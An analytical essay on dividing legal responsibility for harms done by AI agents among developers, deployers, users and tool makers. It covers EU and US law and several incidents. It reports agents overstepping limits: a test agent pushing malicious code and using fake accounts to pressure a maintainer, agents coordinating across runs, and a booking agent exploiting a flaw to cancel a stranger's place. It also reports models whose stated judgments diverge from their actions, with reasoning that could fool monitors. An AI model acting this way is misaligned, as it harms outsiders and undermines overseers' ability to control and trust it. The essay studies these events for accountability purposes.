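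When an AI agent acts directly, it takes the place of the person who could most easily have stopped the harm. If sending the inspection cancellations had been a property manager's job, she would have known what she was doing and could have refused. Without her, perhaps nobody both knew of the danger and could act on it at the time. An investigator must then look at the earlier decision to let the agent cancel inspections without approval, which someone may have made by leaving a default setting unchanged.

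The but-for test is weaker when an AI agent is pursuing a goal. If the inspection firm had refused to postpone, the agent might have cancelled the contract and found a firm that would agree. The first firm can then say that refusing would have made no difference. Replaceable officials give the same excuse, and it fails in both cases under Hart and Honoré's repaired version of the test.

Long-term planning delays harm, and the delay mostly makes the cause harder to prove. No single postponement was dangerous, so an investigator needs to see the whole series and know the reason for it. Chan and colleagues warn that analysing one decision is unlikely to explain an overall plan. By the second winter, the developer may have replaced the model, the company that sold the agent may have deleted its records, and the employee who chose the settings may have left.

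Even so, if the landlord has a duty to keep the boilers safe, she has it no matter who books the inspections, and neglecting it makes her an important cause of the illness. Agents probably make less difference in fields such as housing, medicine and aviation, where someone already has a specific duty to prevent the harm, than in fields where nobody had thought to assign one.

### The chain around an agent

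In the boiler case, the developer trained the model. A property-software company, the deployer, turned the model into an agent and offered it to landlords. Other companies supplied the email and calendar services the agent used. The landlord was the user. The inspection firm may have had its own booking agent, which accepted each new date without requesting a reason.

| Contributor | What it controls | What it often cannot see |
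|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, safeguards and testing before release | The tools, permissions and setting the agent will have |
| Deployer | The agent's standing instructions, permissions and monitoring | How the model learned its behaviour, and all its weaknesses |
| Tool makers | What an outside program can do through their services | Whether an agent is acting, and for what purpose |
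| User | The task and its stated limits | The steps between the task and the result |
| Operators of other agents | The replies and information their agents send | The first agent's instructions |

The European Union's AI Act divides duties along a similar chain, among providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Under the Act, the landlord is the deployer and the property-software company is a system provider.

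Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that this division suits agents poorly because a company can have a duty without the knowledge needed to carry it out. A model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when another company connects the model to particular tools. Companies further down the chain know the setting in which the agent is used, but must judge its risks from what the provider tells them. If that information is late or too general, they have a legal duty they cannot carry out. Gardhouse and colleagues add that these companies also need the technical means to monitor or override the agent.

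A 2026 amendment deals with part of this. If a company changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the company takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must help by sharing documentation, known failures and access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. This resembles Nissenbaum's complaint about ownership without liability, since a company can sell an adaptable product and leave the buyer to deal with the consequences of adapting it.

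Many companies that make tools for agents have no role in the EU AI Act. An agent that can send payments is more dangerous than one that can only write text, yet the company that supplies the payment service may be neither a model provider nor a system provider. The Act relies mainly on contracts to make suppliers of components share information with providers of high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts will be enough. They argue that when several agents interact, managing them safely requires information that no single company can gather. They suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report.

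This is a legal analysis of how the Act is likely to work, and there is little enforcement to test it against. Legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The voluntary code of practice for model providers narrows the gap somewhat, because it calls for testing the most capable models with tools and as parts of larger systems. But a developer cannot test every combination of tools its customers might choose.

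### The July 2026 test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the task 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

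In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The outcome to explain is therefore the attack on outsiders, whether or not it did any damage. AISI thought that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

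AISI created most of the conditions. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. No system monitored the runs in real time, and the security team noticed the problem only when it saw data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

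How much AISI should have foreseen is debatable. It did not expect the behaviour to be so extensive or severe, but it admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. By Thompson's standard, this admission matters more than AISI's surprise, because an institute that measures how well models can hack should expect that one might hack a system it shouldn't. In AISI's defence, these settings were common practice among testers, and it had seemed unnecessary to explicitly prohibit such conduct in models that had received alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as intended.

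Anthropic trained the model and let AISI run it without the filters. It could have trained the model differently, though nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. It could more easily have required safeguards for the unfiltered version, such as live monitoring or a restricted network. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained access to real systems during tests in three other incidents. AISI had stopped its runs two days earlier, so that report came too late to warn it.

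Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when AISI's findings came out in August, Anthropic told the press they showed "the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely. Thompson would probably have found this as unhelpful as the 9/11 commission's "failure of imagination", since it does not identify anyone who should have acted differently. In its own report, AISI was much more specific about its mistakes.

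The agents also brought in contributors that nobody had chosen. Mythos 5 used GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, as well as Tor and a file-transfer service. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This connected runs that AISI had set up separately. A list of contributors based on the test plan would have missed these services and the connections between runs, which is a problem for any law that assigns roles in advance.

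### What the replays imply

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation, which helps separate AISI's contribution from Anthropic's. During long tasks, an agent periodically condenses its work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

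With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Both organisations appear to have contributed to the attack. Evidence that the maintainer was real did not change the model's conduct, which suggests a fault in its training. An explicit prohibition prevented 22 of 25 attacks, which suggests that AISI's failure to give one also mattered. If either better training or a clear instruction would have prevented the attack, both omissions were causes of it, like the separate lapses before the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The figures are only a rough guide to the real event, because the researchers put the prohibition in the summary with the other additions.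 A tester would normally put it in the original instructions, where it might have worked better.

The mismatch between answers and actions also limits what a deployer can learn by asking a model. A business that asked Mythos 5 whether it should attack a real person would have been reassured, and might then have given it too much freedom. Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that this would harm real people. The size of the mismatch depended partly on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch.

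A deployer also cannot rely on reading the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often used poor inferences to justify continuing. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can make misconduct look acceptable to a monitoring system.

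Newer Claude models did better in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they were more aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think test awareness may partly explain the improvement in one of them, Opus 5.5. The dispute matters for responsibility because, if training made the difference, Anthropic had a workable alternative, or at least has one now. If the newer models merely recognised the test, nobody has yet shown that a developer can prevent the behaviour in real use, and the case for restricting what agents can access is stronger.

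Ignorance is now a weaker excuse for anyone who runs such a test, because they have a public account of the mistake to learn from, as NASA did after the Challenger inquiry. By September, AISI was checking for this behaviour before a model's release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the new OpenAI model attacked outsiders more often than two of its predecessors had.

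AISI and Anthropic examined an event to which both had contributed, and they shared their findings as they went. Each also had some interest in what the findings emphasised. AISI arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the event separately. This fits Thompson's view that overseers need independence as well as knowledge, and METR can have both only because AISI and Anthropic agreed to share their records.

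### When one company does everything

In the three incidents that Anthropic reported on July 30, Anthropic had again allowed the models to run without cyber safeguards, but the models reached the internet because a third party had misconfigured its test environment. AISI had decided to give its agents internet access, whereas this third party apparently made an error, so it has a stronger case for pleading ignorance. That excuse still depends on whether the third party should have checked its settings.

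In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, one company, OpenAI, had built the models, ran the agents and conducted the test. AISI lists the breach among incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned action when instructed only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI could not blame another company for the training or the test settings, so outsiders could see at once which organisation should answer for the breach. Within OpenAI, however, different people may have trained the model, designed the test and secured the network, so an investigator trying to establish which of them was responsible would still face the problem of many hands.

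## Proposals to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users

In August 2026, Australian media reported that a man named Andrew had asked his AI agent to book him into fitness classes. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes what followed. The agent found and used a flaw in the gym's booking system to book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It then found that any user could cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from a waiting list that Andrew wanted to move up. The agent could not restore the stranger's place, according to AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber security organisation.

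The harm was trivial, but several parties contributed to it. Anthropic developed the model, Claude. The makers of OpenClaw, a program that lets a model control a user's computer, offered the agent to the public, so they come closest to being the deployer. Andrew was the user, but he also made some choices a deployer usually makes, because he ran the program himself. The supplier of the booking system had left out a basic check.

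Accounts differ on what Andrew had asked for when the agent removed the stranger. Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* quotes a news report in which Andrew first asked whether the agent could move him to the top of the list. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* puts the first cancellation before any such request. If Andrew did ask, he should have realised that somebody else might lose a place. American and European rules would not normally govern a dispute at an Australian gym, but applying them to this one shows how they differ.

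### Relying on negligence law

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) argues that negligence and existing law on defective products can deal with today's agents after some adjustment. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Under a common American test, named after the judge Learned Hand, people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Herbosch argues on economic grounds that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, usually the developer, who chooses the training data and the safeguards. But a doctor who relies on a tool despite knowing its error rate may be better placed to prevent a mistake.

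On this test, the supplier of the booking system looks the most careless, because checking who owns a reservation before cancelling it is easy and routine. OpenClaw's makers could have made the agent wait for approval before it cancelled anything. It is less clear what Anthropic could have done with reasonable effort, since nobody yet knows how to train a model to reliably avoid such behaviour.

An agent's unpredictable behaviour does not necessarily rule out a negligence claim. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, convened by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It points out that the law usually requires people to foresee the type of harm but not how it happens. A company might not foresee that its trading agent would steal from other people's accounts, but it could foresee that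 the agent might lose people money. Thompson holds executives to much the same standard. Some members of the group went further and suggested that everyone involved with agents has accepted the risk of surprises, because agents are known to be unpredictable. Taken literally, this would leave little difference between negligence and liability without fault.

Proving what caused the harm is harder. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice, under which a patient can recover damages for a lost chance of avoiding harm. If better testing would have prevented 40% of such cancellations, the stranger would recover 40% of the loss. Courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself. If an autonomous car runs a red light, for example, a court need not examine the software, according to the law professor Anat Lior in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

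These methods help only if somebody was careless. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports the law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that nobody may be liable under current law when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, and perhaps nobody intended the agent to break into the booking system. If everyone also took reasonable care, the stranger would have no negligence claim either, which leaves a legal responsibility gap. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, therefore wants the law changed. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds gaps, especially for model developers.

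Herbosch and Weil disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Herbosch concedes that existing law gives developers too little incentive to make AI safe, and would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, making developers liable without proof of negligence. The Trump administration is more confident in existing law. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks prefer it to new rules.

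The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts would probably not impose strict liability on the makers of a technology that judges consider socially useful. Strict liability applies even when the defendant took reasonable care. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security, although norms about what counts as reasonable care are still forming.

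### Making developers pay regardless of care

Negligence and strict liability both give a developer a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would have to pay for. If harm occurs even though everyone was careful, the victim bears the loss under negligence and the developer bears it under strict liability. Under strict liability, developers also have a reason to release fewer risky agents, and courts do not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months.

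Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of such a law, the CLAIM Act, in October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. If the draft covered a loss as small as the stranger's, the stranger could sue Anthropic without showing that it had done anything wrong.

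The main objection is that the developer would pay for other people's choices. Anthropic did not decide how the gym's system handled cancellations, or whether OpenClaw would seek approval. Members of the Singapore group worried that strict liability could have no clear limit and could make the people it protects less careful. Herbosch adds that it could discourage developers from releasing imperfect but useful tools. Letting the developer recover part of the money from careless deployers would answer some of these objections, but the developer would have to prove that the deployers were careless.

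The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) avoids much of the objection by covering only catastrophes. This model bill would make the developer of a frontier AI model strictly liable if the model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, whether in one event or over 12 months. The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, compares frontier development to blasting and storing explosives. It argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

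The model bill exempts deployers and users from this liability and voids contracts that make them reimburse the developer. Deployers and users could still be liable for negligence, because the bill leaves existing claims in place. The rule is plausible for disasters that would bankrupt any deployer, but it would do nothing for the stranger at the gym, or for most people whom agents are likely to harm.

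Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Operators' liability would depend on what they knew about the damage the agent would do.

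This would close part of the gap in the hacking law, because prosecutors would not need to show that a developer intended the attack. Anthropic knows that its models can hack, so a case like Andrew's would depend on its safeguards. But a developer that had used every reasonable safeguard would not be liable, and the victim would again bear the loss. The threat of prison also makes a vague standard more worrying than in a civil case.

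None of these federal proposals is law, and bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's call for new AI rules as at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House.

### Moving responsibility towards professionals

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025 but not enacted, would protect developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about their models and tell professionals about known limitations. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and the bill would not govern self-driving vehicles, according to NBC News.

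The best argument for the bill is that a doctor knows the patient, has professional training and can refuse to follow a bad recommendation. Making the doctor liable for careless reliance gives the doctor a reason to check the model's output. This works well for a model that only suggests a diagnosis, but less well for an agent that has already changed a prescription or missed a court deadline by the time the professional looks. Publishing a model's weaknesses also does not give a busy doctor the time or skill to catch each mistake, so the bill could put the doctor in Elish's moral crumple zone.

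The bill would not help in Andrew's case because he was not a professional serving a client. The principle behind it also fits him poorly. He works in technology, but most people who ask an agent to book a class could not be expected to know how its software handles cancellations.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would place most liability on developers. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a deployer could ask a court to dismiss a claim if the developer was available and solvent.

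### Removing the autonomy defence

California has already changed its law in a more limited way. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Anita Srinivasan, writing as a law student at Berkeley, calls this an important principle.

AB 316 does not create strict liability. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that they did not cause it or that someone else was more at fault. In the booking case, Anthropic, OpenClaw's makers and Andrew could not blame the agent, but they could still blame one another and the booking system, so the law does not solve the problem of many hands.

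### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Victims must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its ability to learn after release.

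Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built into the product or connected to it. For an AI agent, these could be the company that sells it and the developer of its model. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is liable as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and in some cases from a warehouse and delivery company, a distributor or an online platform. A business or person that only uses the agent is not liable under the directive, though national negligence law may still apply.

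When several companies are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several, so the victim can recover the whole loss from any one of them. That company may then seek contributions from the others under national law. A company cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that an outsider also contributed, for example by leaving a security flaw. Nor can it exclude its liability to the victim by contract.

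Under the directive, if a victim presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions.

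A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. A developer might use it for behaviour that no known test would have found, but it would be hard to use for a kind of behaviour that AISI and the developers have already described in public.

The directive covers death, personal injury including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and financial loss that does not result from one of the listed kinds of damage. Discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves. Only individuals can claim compensation.

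The stranger at the gym would therefore probably get nothing. Losing a place in a queue is not an injury, and the deleted reservation was a record in a business's system. The gym could not claim either, because it is a company. These restrictions seriously limit the directive's use for agents in general, since much of what they do, such as moving money and making bookings, is more likely to cause financial loss than injury. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could matter for OpenClaw.

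### Who pays when someone cannot

Dividing liability into fixed shares can leave nobody with enough reason to prevent the harm. Suppose agents built on one model will cause $1m of losses in a year, and the law assigns 30% to the developer, 50% to the deployer and 20% to the users. The developer could prevent all the losses for $400,000. The spending would be worthwhile overall, but it would save the developer only $300,000 in liability, so a developer that considers only its own costs would not do it.

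The parties could solve this problem by bargaining. The deployer stands to lose $500,000, so it could pay the developer $150,000 towards the fix, which would then cost the developer less than its own share. This is realistic with one large deployer, but if there are a thousand small ones, each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. A court could also avoid the problem by assigning a larger share to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, as Herbosch's reasoning suggests, but it would need to know what each party could have done.

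Joint and several liability makes no difference to this calculation while everyone can pay. The developer might have to pay the victims $1m at first, but it would recover $700,000 from the others and end up with the same $300,000 bill. The rule matters when someone is insolvent:

| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Users pay | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares, all solvent | $300,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $1m |
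| Separate shares, deployer insolvent | $300,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several, deployer insolvent | $800,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $1m |
| Joint and several, missing share divided in proportion to fault | $600,000 | $0 | $400,000 | $1m |

The third row assumes that the developer pays the victims and can recover only the users' own share. Some legal systems use the rule in the last row, which divides the $500,000 that the deployer cannot pay between the developer and the users in the ratio of their shares, 30 to 20. Under either rule, a developer that expects its deployers to go bankrupt has reason to spend the $400,000 and to be careful about which deployers it sells to.

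The objection to joint and several liability is that a party with 30% of the responsibility may pay 80% of the damages. This seems less unfair when the alternative is that victims with no responsibility bear half the loss. It is harder to defend when the only solvent party is small. If both the developer and the deployer were insolvent, the users could owe the full $1m. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids this by imposing joint and several liability only on frontier developers. Compulsory insurance for deployers would also protect victims, without making the developer pay the deployer's share.

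### Tracing the failure

All these rules depend on finding out what happened. Even under strict liability, a victim must show whose agent did the damage, and a company that pays the whole loss needs evidence to recover contributions from the others. IMDA distinguishes the difficulty of dividing blame when all the facts are known from the difficulty of discovering the facts, which may cost too much or be prevented by trade secrets. Some members of its working group thought that courts could manage, as they do in other technical disputes. Others considered it nearly impossible for a claimant to find out what went wrong inside a learning system.

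The booking case was easy to trace because the agent told Andrew what it had done. But IMDA cautions that a model's explanation of its actions may not match how it arrived at them. The gym would have more trouble tracing the cancellation if it had only its own records, which might show the cancellation but not that an agent made it.

Responsibility is harder to trace when agents delegate tasks to other agents. One company's agent might pass part of a task to a second company's agent, which then uses a third company's agent, and a miscommunication among them might cause harm. Srinivasan points out that no human chose this combination, and that the first company may not know the third was involved. She proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable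 identity, because the record is of little use if nobody can connect the agents in it to companies.

An identifier should probably also lead to whoever is running the agent. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard to treat agents somewhat as medieval English law treated animals. Owners would be responsible for their agents as they were for their dogs, and the law would regulate dangerous ones more closely. High-risk agents that nobody owned or controlled would be like wolves, which people tried to eliminate. The comparison is useful because it treats ownership as something to establish before an agent acts, much like naming Thompson's overseers in advance.

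Several US proposals would improve the records kept about AI agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for tamper-proof logs and inventories of agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. A separate bill would require companies to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including model weights, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Detailed logs create a privacy risk, because the log of an agent that reads someone's email and bank statements will be full of private information.

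Even good logs need interpreting to determine which agent caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. The researchers then had language models identify both from the logs. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

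Better methods soon raised the second figure. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), West, Weng and colleagues had a model propose a correction to a suspected step and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This method found the faulty step in about 47% of the logs from automatically generated systems and 29% of those from hand-built ones, compared with 17% and 12% for their baseline. Both papers used older models, and current ones may well do better. But a court would want stronger evidence than this before ordering a company to pay.

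The benchmark's definition of a decisive error is also a version of the but-for test, so it fails in the same way when two agents each make a mistake that would have ruined the task on its own. The correct answer on the benchmark is an agent rather than a person or company. Andrew's case involved only one agent, and identifying it doesn't settle how much of the fault belongs to Anthropic, OpenClaw's makers, Andrew and the supplier of the booking system.
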